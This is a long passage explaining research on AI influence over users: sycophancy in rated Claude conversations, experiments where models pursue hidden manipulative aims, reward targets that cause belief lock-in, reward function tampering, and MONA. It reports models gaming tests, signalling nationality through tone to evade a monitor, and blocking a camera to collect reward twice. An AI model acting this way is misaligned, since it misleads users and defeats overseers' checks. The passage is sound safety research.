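These frequencies come from Anthropic's summary, which also gives a rate of between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for mild cases. Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's beliefs. The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

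Users typically asked for the verdict or the script and accepted it with little resistance, so most of this isn't manipulation in the usual sense. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and it rarely made things up outright. But if users reward such replies, a model trained on their ratings will learn to give more of them, whether or not the users asked for them.

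To find out whether users reward them, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. They compared the share of thumbs up in each group with the share in all rated conversations.

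| | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The left-hand column is what we would expect if people like being told they are right and having difficult decisions made for them. An AI trained to maximise thumbs-up ratings at that moment would have an incentive to do both more often.

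The right-hand column suggests that collecting scores later would correct some of this. Someone who asks Claude to write to an ex-partner may be delighted with the draft, but after sending it, they may see that it did damage or feel that the words weren't theirs. One summary of such cases includes the remark "I should have listened to my own intuition". A score collected then would count against the draft.

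But a later verdict doesn't help people who have come to believe something false. In the main sample, most of the users who adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them went on believing them, some after losing money or damaging relationships. These users, who are in much the same position as influenced Bob, were still more likely than average to give a thumbs up in the rated conversations.

Three problems limit what these ratings can show. The classifier used regret as one sign of distorted actions and value judgements, so the low ratings in those groups are partly a result of the definition. The two columns also contain different conversations, so they don't show individual users changing their minds. And people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to report it. The definition is less of a problem for the result on beliefs, because there the classifier could look for false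 beliefs that the user still held.

The study also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model that developers use in RLHF. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and examined which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing the top answer from a larger set optimises harder for the preference model's approval, but it did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

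This result is better than the raw thumbs ratings suggested, but it also means the preference model offered no real protection. The grading model was inconsistent and the prompts weren't typical, so we can't tell from this test how a whole training run would turn out.

Trends over time are hard to interpret. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. New Claude models came out shortly before that increase, but the rise was gradual, and different people may have been giving ratings. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Both trends could be real if people were bringing more personal decisions to Claude. Anthropic considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient, since users often invite the chatbot to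 take over.

### Can a chatbot change people's minds when told to?

Experiments can show more easily than conversation records whether a chatbot changed what someone believed, because researchers can ask people before and after. In the two large experiments from 2026 described here, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden aim. The results are therefore about what models can do to people when told to, and they don't show that training on approval teaches models to do it.

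Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In another, they gave it the same kind of aim but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

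In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. The two versions were about equally persuasive on policy, and both changed more views than the cards. The tactics made more difference in the investment task, where they strengthened more people's existing views, and in the supplement task, where only the version with manipulative instructions beat the cards at reversing opinions. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions about supplements. Responses in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

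Producing more than three times as many manipulative replies therefore gave no measurable advantage on policy. One possible explanation is that the amount of factual information in a model's replies is a main source of its persuasive power, as Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in an earlier study. A model rewarded for changing minds might then learn to present many facts on one side before it learned to use guilt. None of the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted covers a one-sided selection of true facts.

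Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied everyday requests for advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Each of 1,035 people chatted with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some chats the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI. In others it had a benign hidden aim or none.

People's agreement with a related statement moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100, in either direction. That average includes conversations without a hidden aim, so it doesn't measure manipulation. But a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief. The shifts were almost the same size in a smaller repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

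The researchers then ran the transcripts through four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak, at 0.14. Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly to predict each person's new rating. The shifts the models predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46.

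Williams and colleagues tested a filter that looks for harmful behaviour in the text. This kind of filter can misjudge a conversation's effect, because manipulative wording can fail to influence the user and mild wording can change their mind. Predicting the effect on the user's beliefs would be a more direct check, although a developer who wanted a persuasive chatbot could train on the same predictions.

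Neither experiment followed participants long enough to find out whether the changes lasted. Shen and colleagues cite research by Thomas Costello and colleagues that comes closer to Bob's case. In 2024 Costello's team reported that conversations with an AI had durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026 they reported that language models can also persuade people to believe in conspiracies.

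Some developers have made their models less willing to help with harmful persuasion. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for things like radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. Newer models have since replaced these. The test also doesn't measure sycophancy, because a model can refuse to write propaganda and still tell a lonely user whatever will earn a thumbs up.

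## Does scoring by the person's original or ideal preferences prevent manipulation?

Flattery pays off in training because users rate a chatbot after it has flattered them. A designer could instead fix the judge before the AI does anything. The simplest such target is *initial reward*, which scores every step by the cognitive state the person starts in:

U_IR(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all)

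Scoring by the person's original or ideal preferences is meant to remove the AI's incentive to change their preferences, because the changed preferences don't affect the score. This works in several of the earlier examples. If Bob starts out natural, the AI never shows him conspiracy content, however long the horizon, because influenced Bob's enthusiasm doesn't count. Ivan's app stays silent because his generous mood no longer affects the scores. Alice's assistant can't raise its score by soothing her worries about her health, because the whole run is scored by the preferences she had when she asked it to refuse unhealthy food.

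Developers come close to this target when they learn a reward model first and then optimise it over long conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a user wants at the start, then train the chatbot on simulated conversations to satisfy those initial preferences as fully as possible. If the user initially endorses an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot will encourage it, even if the user would have come to doubt it on their own.

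### Lock-in

The same thing happens to Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, because his starting scores then favour the content at every step. He would return to his natural state after one step if the AI did nothing, but the optimal policy keeps him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*, adapting the term from discussions of "value lock-in", in which advanced AI fixes the values of a whole society.

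Suppose a friend talks Bob out of his beliefs halfway through. The AI shows him the content again on the next step because his starting scores give that step +100, even though he would now give it −100. The AI does this even on the last step, when an AI maximising real-time reward would leave him alone.

Asking Bob for new scores from time to time may not help. If the AI keeps influencing him until he is next asked, he will repeat that he wants the content. Designers also rarely start with people whose preferences haven't already been influenced. Someone who installs a new assistant may have spent years using recommender systems that shaped their tastes.

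In the cooking game, lock-in is physical. The person's taste, θ, ranges from 0 (only likes carrying plates) to 1 (only likes carrying onions). Each onion the person delivers is worth θ to them and each plate is worth 1 − θ, in addition to the points for a finished soup. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate halves θ.

Suppose the person starts at θ = 0, wanders to the far side of the kitchen and finds nothing to do there. On the way back, they could drop an onion into a pot with almost no effort. This would help the score, but it would also raise θ to ½. For each soup, they would then get 3 × ½ = 1.5 points for carrying the onions and only ½ for carrying the plate, so they would want to spend more time on onions. By their starting scores, carrying onions is worth nothing in itself, and every plate they stop carrying loses a point. The robot therefore blocks them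 from reaching the onion or the pot.

The robot physically removes one of the person's options, without deceiving them or playing on their feelings. This is closer to coercion than to manipulation, although the robot makes no threat. The person's starting preferences even favour delivering this one onion, because it helps the score. The robot prevents the delivery only because it would change the person's taste. Under real-time reward, the same robot blocked the plates to make the person like onions.

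### Influence away from the starting preferences

Scoring by a person's initial preferences doesn't always leave the person unchanged. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue this ambition on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would then dislike living as a poet.

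Unhappy Derek gives each step of a poet's life −10. Suppose ambitious Derek gives it +5, and gives 0 to a step without poetry. By his starting scores, ten steps as a poet are worth +50, so the AI encourages him and keeps encouraging him. But he is ambitious only at the start of the first step, so his real-time reward is

5 + 9 × (−10) = −85.

If unhappy Derek's score were −1,000 instead of −10, the AI would do the same thing, because its calculation doesn't include that score. The experienced reward under this target can therefore be arbitrarily bad.

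Some people will side with ambitious Derek. Artists sometimes give up happiness for their work, and under the present-aim theory, Derek should pursue what he cares about now. Carroll and colleagues consider the AI's policy undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. The AI's persistence after Derek has changed his mind is harder to defend. Parfit's Russian nobleman asked his wife to hold him to his ideals, but Derek has made no such request.

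In the more ordinary case of clickbait, initial reward favours clickbait on every step, whereas real-time reward favoured it only on the last. This is because initial reward scores every step by the preferences of a reader who still trusts the feed and rates clickbait above news. It never counts the preferences the reader has after becoming disillusioned.

Derek's unhappiness and the reader's disillusionment are side effects of giving the starting self what it wants, and the AI doesn't benefit from either. Initial reward removes the AI's incentive to make the judge more generous, but gives it no reason to avoid such side effects.

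### Agents that follow the current reward function

One way to reduce lock-in is to let the judge change but have the AI plan as if it won't. Everitt and colleagues analyse this design for machines whose reward function is a computer program that users can update. A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the rewards it will receive, so it may get more reward by altering the program or avoiding updates to it than by doing its task. Everitt and colleagues call both behaviours *reward function tampering*.

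In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and gets rewards for what ends up in a goal area. One setting fixes the reward for a rock and another fixes the reward for a diamond, each at +1 or −1. The agent can flip a setting by stepping on its tile. The user wants only diamonds, but the program rewards rocks at first. The user corrects the settings if the agent passes by.

Everitt and colleagues address this by making the agent judge every future it imagines by its current reward function. At step k, they replace the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which uses the function in force at each later step t, with the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which uses the function from step k throughout. The first sum is real-time reward in different notation.

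The designer must still decide whether the agent takes into account that a future update will change its behaviour. If it does, an agent that currently wants rocks will foresee that meeting the user would make it collect diamonds instead. Otherwise, the agent plans as if it will keep choosing actions by its current function, even though it won't.

| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
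| Uses the current function and foresees the effects of updates | Leaves the settings alone but avoids the user |
| Uses the current function and ignores the effects of updates | Leaves the settings alone and doesn't avoid the user |

The third agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, so it has no reason to manipulate the user into giving it a different one. This holds however capable the agent is, provided that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions.

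The guarantee is also limited. Although the agent doesn't avoid the user, it has no reason to look for the user. It optimizes only its current objective, so before the user corrects it, it might push the diamonds into a corner where it can't get them out. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

The second assumption is a serious problem if the reward function represents a person's preferences, because people act on their preferences. In the kitchen, the person's taste determines which jobs they do. A robot that ignores every future change in its own objective can still gain by preventing a change in that taste, because the change would affect which jobs the person does.

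Carroll and colleagues point out that this design is essentially initial reward with the starting point reset to the present at every step. The reset helps Bob if his friend talks him out of his beliefs, because the AI then adopts natural Bob's scores and leaves him alone. But while he is influenced, the AI keeps showing him the content, so he is still locked in. Derek's assistant encourages him while he is ambitious and stops once he is unhappy. If his ambition returned, the assistant would start encouraging him again.

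### Assistants with an outdated picture of their users

The effects of lock-in could add up if everyone had an assistant that relied on their past values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* studies this with a mathematical model and simulations. Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind represent each person's values by a point V, the assistant's picture of those values by a point M, and the values that would best suit the person's circumstances by a point E. At each step:

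- M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, as the assistant learns about the person;
- V moves a fraction α of the way towards M, as the assistant influences the person;
- V also moves a fraction w of the way towards E, as the person learns from experience.

The simulations add random changes and the influence of other people. By default, they run for 10,000 steps with 1,000 people, whose values have 60 dimensions. α measures how strongly the assistant pulls people towards their past values. The paper calls this "alignment strength", though it acknowledges that this isn't the term's standard meaning.

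If circumstances drift at a constant speed, a person with no social influences eventually lags behind them by the distance they drift in (α + λ)/(λw) steps. The table uses the default values λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. Its last column covers an extension in which institutions follow people's values, assuming the institutions do so as quickly as people learn from experience.

| Strength of the assistant's pull, α | How far the person lags behind, in steps | Pace of social change, relative to outside pressures |
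|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 1/7 |

The assistant's picture of the person is always 1/λ = 10 steps out of date, however strong its pull. Someone with a lag of 120 steps therefore finds that the assistant understands them as well as it would if their lag were 40, and keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". After a sudden, large change in circumstances in one simulation, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 remained poorly adapted but kept using its assistants heavily.

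These assistants do keep learning, so they don't rely on a fixed snapshot as initial reward does. A true snapshot corresponds to λ = 0. After a single permanent change in circumstances, the person would then move only

w/(α + w) = 0.05/0.15 = 1/3

of the way to the new E when α = 0.1, and would stay there. With any λ above zero, they would eventually get all the way.

The model shows how lock-in can accumulate, but it is weak evidence that real assistants will cause it. It uses no data from people, and it assumes that the assistant can only pull people towards their past values, never help them learn. The paper proves that a stronger pull always increases the long-run error in the single-person model with constant drift, but this follows fairly directly from that assumption about the assistant.

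Faster learning by the assistant reduces the problem. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 shortens the lag from 40 steps to 24. Tomašev and colleagues also propose weakening the pull, and speeding up the assistant's learning, whenever the person's values are far from E. But the assistant would then have to know which values suit the person best, which is much of what the dispute over targets is about.

### The preferences someone would have had anyway

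*Natural-shifts reward* tries to allow for change without letting the AI steer it. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing:

U_NS(ξ) = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The inner sum weights the score of each cognitive state the person could be in at step t by that state's probability under the inaction policy. The AI's actions can't alter these weights. The 2022 simulations of recommender systems similarly scored recommendations by the tastes users would otherwise have had.

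If Bob starts out influenced, an AI optimizing this target lets him return to his natural preferences. Without the AI, he would be influenced at the start of the first step and natural from then on. Over three steps, the AI's best policy is to show him the content once and then stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. Under the initial reward target, the AI would have kept him influenced throughout.

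The weights ignore how the person actually turns out, however. Suppose a young woman who hates opera would, if left alone, have a 70% chance of loving it at sixty. If she would score an evening at the opera at +10 if she loved it and −10 if she hated it, the target values that evening at

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = +4.

An AI that sticks to this calculation will send her to the opera at sixty even if she turns out to still hate it.

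Another of Everitt and colleagues' designs has a similar structure. The agent maximises the reward function its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Under assumptions like the earlier ones, its only incentive to influence the actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the hypothetical one. But the agent may ignore a real correction if its users wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. This could include a correction they need to make because the agent's own behaviour has caused a new problem.

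Natural-shifts reward also gives the AI no incentive to help people change for the better. Diana would stay tired without the AI, so the reward scores every step by the preferences she has when tired, and the trainer never nudges her. People's preferences can also change for the worse without the AI. If someone would have joined a cult without it, an AI with this target serves the preferences they would have had as a cult member, even if they never join.

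Scoring by the preferences a person would have had without the AI doesn't help Derek either. He would have stayed ambitious, so his ambitious self scores every step, as under initial reward. The feed also keeps serving clickbait, because a reader who had seen only news would never have become disillusioned.

A system that runs indefinitely also has to decide when the imagined life without AI begins. In one version that Carroll and colleagues consider, the AI makes a new plan at every step, starting from the person's present state. If Bob is already influenced, the best plan is to show him the content once and then stop. But Bob is still influenced when the AI makes its next plan, so it shows him the content again and never reaches the point of stopping, which locks him in again. Avoiding this requires a baseline from before the AI's influence, but estimates of how a person would have lived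 without the AI become more speculative every year.

### Ideal preferences

The remaining option is to choose one cognitive state, θ*, as the right judge and use it throughout:

U(ξ) = R_θ*(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ*(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all)

Carroll and colleagues call scoring by one chosen set of preferences *privileged reward*. The person need not ever hold those preferences, so a designer could use the preferences of an idealised version of them. One example is Firth's ideal observer, who is all-knowing and, in Richard Brandt's description, also impartial, calm and otherwise normal.

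Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) replaces this perfect stranger with improved versions of ourselves. They would know more, think faster, be closer to the people we wish to be, and have grown up further together. Yudkowsky meant the idea for humanity as a whole, but it can also apply to one person. An AI serving Bob would predict what a better-informed Bob would think of the conspiracy content, without having to turn the real Bob into that person.

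Scoring by ideal preferences has a clear advantage over initial and natural-shifts reward, which must treat Bob and Diana alike because their scores have the same structure. An idealised Bob could reject the content while an idealised Diana welcomed the nudge. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with privileged reward if the preferences chosen for scoring lead to good behaviour. But somebody still has to choose those preferences, and nobody can put a person into the ideal state and ask what they prefer.

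An AI would therefore have to infer θ* from imperfect evidence. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that treat the intended reward function as a hidden fact and learn about it from what people say and do. Such an agent can't alter the hidden function, and under their assumptions, its only incentive regarding the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible instead of waiting to meet the user by chance. But the same incentive could lead an agent to forcibly interrogate someone about what they want.

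The agent also needs the designer's assumptions about how evidence relates to the hidden function. It can't check those assumptions against data because it never observes the function. If the assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. For example, an assistant pursuing someone's ideal preferences could treat their protests as confusion that their ideal self wouldn't share.

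Scoring by a person's ideal preferences can reward an AI for moving the person away from them, even when the ideal is correct and perfectly known. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two.

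| | He aims for two and drinks one | He aims for three and drinks two |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the man who aims for two | −1 | 0 |
| Score by the man as he is at the time | −1 | −5 |

Suppose two units is the right amount to want, so the man already has the ideal preference. A judge with that preference still scores the second outcome higher, because in it the man drinks the right amount. The AI therefore frightens him into replacing a correct preference with a mistaken one. Under real-time reward, which led the AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the AI would not manipulate this man.

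The example is contrived, but it isolates a different problem from Derek's. Derek's unhappiness was a side effect of getting what he had wanted. Here the AI uses the man's anxiety to get the result the judge wants. This is manipulation in a fairly ordinary sense, and the AI has a motive for it even though it cannot change the judge's standards.

A judge with ideal preferences would object to frightening people, but the reward functions of a DR-MDP can't score a change in the person, as Nina's case showed. The judge could give alarming messages a low score, but then the AI might find a gentler way to mislead the man about how much water he needs.

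## Does a shorter planning horizon remove the incentive?

Most of the manipulation in the examples so far is a kind of investment. The AI accepts a low score while it converts Bob because of the higher scores that follow. An AI that ignored the future would have no reason to invest. A designer could build one by cutting the horizon to a single step, so that at every step t the AI chooses the action with the highest expected value of

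R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Carroll and colleagues call this target *myopic reward*. Like real-time reward, it scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, but it never adds up the scores.

Myopic reward gets some of the earlier cases right. The AI leaves natural Bob alone however long it runs, and Ivan's app never plays music. But if Bob is already influenced when the AI starts, his current scores favour the content at every step, so the AI keeps him a conspiracy theorist without any planning.

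A one-step horizon also doesn't remove the incentive for influence that is rewarded immediately. RLHF on single replies is roughly myopic, but models trained with it still learn to guess what a user wants to hear and tailor their replies to it.

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

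- It makes more kinds of influence possible. If wearing down someone's resistance takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step runs can't do it during training.
- It gives influence more time to repay its cost. The AI can convert Bob in one step, but under real-time reward this pays only in runs of at least three.
- It brings later harm into the calculation, so influence that backfires stops looking attractive.

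Only the last effect is a reason to prefer a long horizon. That effect doesn't help if influence raises scores permanently, because even a small lasting gain eventually adds up to more than any fixed loss.

### Clickbait and YouTube

Clickbait is the standard example of influence that a system has an incentive to use only when its planning horizon is short, because it leaves readers disillusioned with the feed. Suppose that one step of news restores their trust, and that they score the feed as follows (the numbers are invented).

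| | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Reader who trusts the feed | 8 | 10 |
| Disillusioned reader | 4 | 2 |

A myopic feed influences its readers. It serves clickbait to every reader who trusts it, then news once the reader is disillusioned, then clickbait again. By the readers' own scores, it averages (10 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7 points per step, while a feed that served only news would average 8.

YouTube had a problem of this kind before 2012, when it chose suggestions to attract views. *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* explains that this rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers then abandoned them. YouTube then began to favour suggestions that increased viewing time. This lengthened the horizon, because the value of a suggestion now depended on what happened after the click.

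It also brought new complaints. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By then YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time". The complaints don't show that the longer horizon was to blame, since YouTube had also changed what it measured.

YouTube later explored reinforcement learning with longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded. They warn that a longer horizon could also reward the system for encouraging addictive use, which takes many steps to establish.

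Engineers continue to lengthen planning horizons. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender trained to maximise the discounted reward of a whole session. In estimates from logged data, it performed better than a system trained only to pick items that would get an immediate positive response from users.

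### One kind of influence at every horizon

Carroll and colleagues also give an abstract example in which all three effects appear. In a concrete version, an app can either leave Rosa alone or push a collecting game on her, and it has to stick to its first choice. If the app leaves her alone, she rates every step +1. If it pushes the game, she rates each of the first two steps −10, after which she is hooked. She then rates the third step +9, the fourth +8, the fifth +7 and so on, as the game gets stale.

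Leaving her alone for H steps is worth H. For two or more steps, pushing the game is worth −20 for the first two steps plus H − 2 further scores, which run from 9 down to 12 − H and so average (21 − H)/2. The total is

−20 + (H − 2)(21 − H)/2 = −H²/2 + 23H/2 − 41.

| Horizon H | Push the game | Leave her alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | The app can't hook her in one step |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Possible, but worse |
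| 5 | 4 | 5 | Possible, but worse |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Pushing is optimal |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Pushing is optimal |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Worse again |
| 30 | −146 | 30 | Much worse |

Pushing scores higher when −H²/2 + 21H/2 − 41 is above zero, which happens when H is between about 5.2 and 15.8. After two steps, pushing is 22 points behind. It recovers 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 of those points over the next three steps and moves ahead on the sixth. From the twelfth step onwards, Rosa rates the game lower than she would rate being left alone, and by the sixteenth step the whole advantage has gone.

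Shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to hook her, and so would lengthening it from 4 to 10.

As the horizon grows, the incentive to influence people can even appear and disappear forever. Suppose influence earns 1 point on every step, while inaction earns half a point on the first step and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence scores higher over one step (1 to 0.5) and three steps (3 to 2.5), but lower over two (2 to 2.5) and four (4 to 4.5). Carroll and colleagues don't expect many cases like this in practice. But a real system has many ways to influence people, and each scores higher than inaction over its own range of horizons, so changing the horizon to remove one incentive may create another.

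### Planning depth and episode length

"Horizon" can mean the length of an episode, after which the run ends and nothing more counts, or the planning depth of a system that keeps running. A system of the second kind looks H steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan it finds, and then plans again from its new state.

This difference determines whether the feed serves clickbait. In a two-step episode with a reader who trusts the feed, the best plan is news followed by clickbait, which earns 8 + 10 = 18. A feed that keeps running and plans two steps ahead makes the same plan and serves news. On the next step it plans again, and the best plan still begins with news, so it never reaches the clickbait.

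Replanning does not help Rosa. An app that plans ten steps ahead pushes the game on her, because that is worth 24 over ten steps and leaving her alone is worth only 10. If the app runs for thirty steps, it earns −146 instead of the 30 it would have earned by leaving her alone. Ten steps is long enough to include the benefits of hooking her but too short to include most of the harm.

### How a myopic system becomes far-sighted

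Many recommenders don't plan ahead. They use a model that predicts some long-term measure, such as how long a user will keep watching in this session, and show the item with the highest prediction. The company then retrains the model on the results and repeats the process. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube worked roughly like this in 2016.

Suppose each of Bob's sessions has three steps and the measure is the total of his scores for the rest of the session. At first the system does nothing except occasionally show the content at random to collect data.

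Showing natural Bob the content on the first step initially looks like a bad idea. He scores it −100, then influenced Bob scores the system's return to doing nothing −100, and on the last step he is natural again and gives +10. The total is −190, compared with 30 for doing nothing throughout. But in the data, showing Bob the content when he is already influenced leads to a higher total, so after retraining the system shows it to him whenever he is in that state.

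Two steps at +100 now follow the first showing, so its total becomes −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than 30. After a second round of retraining, the system converts natural Bob at the start of each session, although it only ever chooses the option with the highest predicted number.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this process *policy improvement*. Each round estimates how well the current policy does after each possible choice, then switches to the choices with the best estimates. If the estimates are accurate enough, repeated rounds lead to the policy that is optimal over the full period the measure covers. The effective horizon of such a recommender is therefore the longest period its measures cover, not a single step. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate estimates are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that companies filter and reorder recommendations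 afterwards. Nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect.

Competition between learners can also make them far-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that can improve their results by changing the data they will receive later. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would.

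In one of their tests, a learner tries to minimise the squared error of its predictions for two random numbers, each averaging zero. The intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected error now but removes a source of error later.

Another test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

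| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated on the last step | +½ | 0 |
| Defected on the last step | −½ | −1 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now, but it lowers the next step's reward by one point. Constant cooperation averages 0 per step and constant defection averages −½, but a truly myopic agent still defects. Cooperation is the warning sign because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve a later situation.

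Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimised only the current step, but those that happened to invest in the future were often in a better position when the learners were compared, so the copying spread their behaviour. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

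Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed without any competition. In three of five runs, an agent with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent mostly repeated its last action, so it usually cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, and defected after defecting, which earns −½. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which showing an article always increased interest in its topic. Population-based training made the feed's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. To prevent this, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made earlier. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests but didn't work in the news feed.

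The researchers built the drift in interests into their simulation, so the result shows only that competition can increase that drift. But a company selects in much the same way when it tries several versions of a recommender and keeps whichever performed best that month.

### One-step optimisation with a far-sighted judge

Even a truly myopic AI has a serious drawback, which is that many useful actions pay off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose leaving the foresight to an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the AI chooses the action a that maximises

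rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In Bob's case, showing him the content for the first time still earns an immediate reward of −100, and the later scores of +100 no longer offset it. The AI shows natural Bob the content only if the overseer's approval for doing so is more than 110 points higher than for doing nothing. An overseer who thought Bob would be happier as a conspiracy theorist could still lead the AI to convert him, but training could no longer discover that plan without the overseer.

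Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has an instrumental control incentive on its current state, reward and approval, but none on later states or rewards. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about an action's consequences.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. The model got a higher measured reward than it did under MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

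In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided the case from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and expressed doubts about identical finances when the applicant was English. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

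The third task was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it saw this happen. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward twice, which the MONA agent didn't do. When the overseer's estimates were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. But even with very noisy estimates, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task without learning to block the camera.

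However, approval has to be independent of real outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval for each rewritten application on how well a separate, fixed model decided the case using it, and the signalling through tone came back.

This is a problem for the simulated hindsight that Liang and colleagues used with their shopping chatbot, because hindsight rewards the AI for arranging outcomes that look good for reasons the judges don't notice. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep judgements based on foresight and deal with misleading single replies in other ways. MONA itself does nothing about those replies, so it doesn't prevent sycophancy. Each step also has to be short enough for the overseer to evaluate, since manipulation can happen within one long step.

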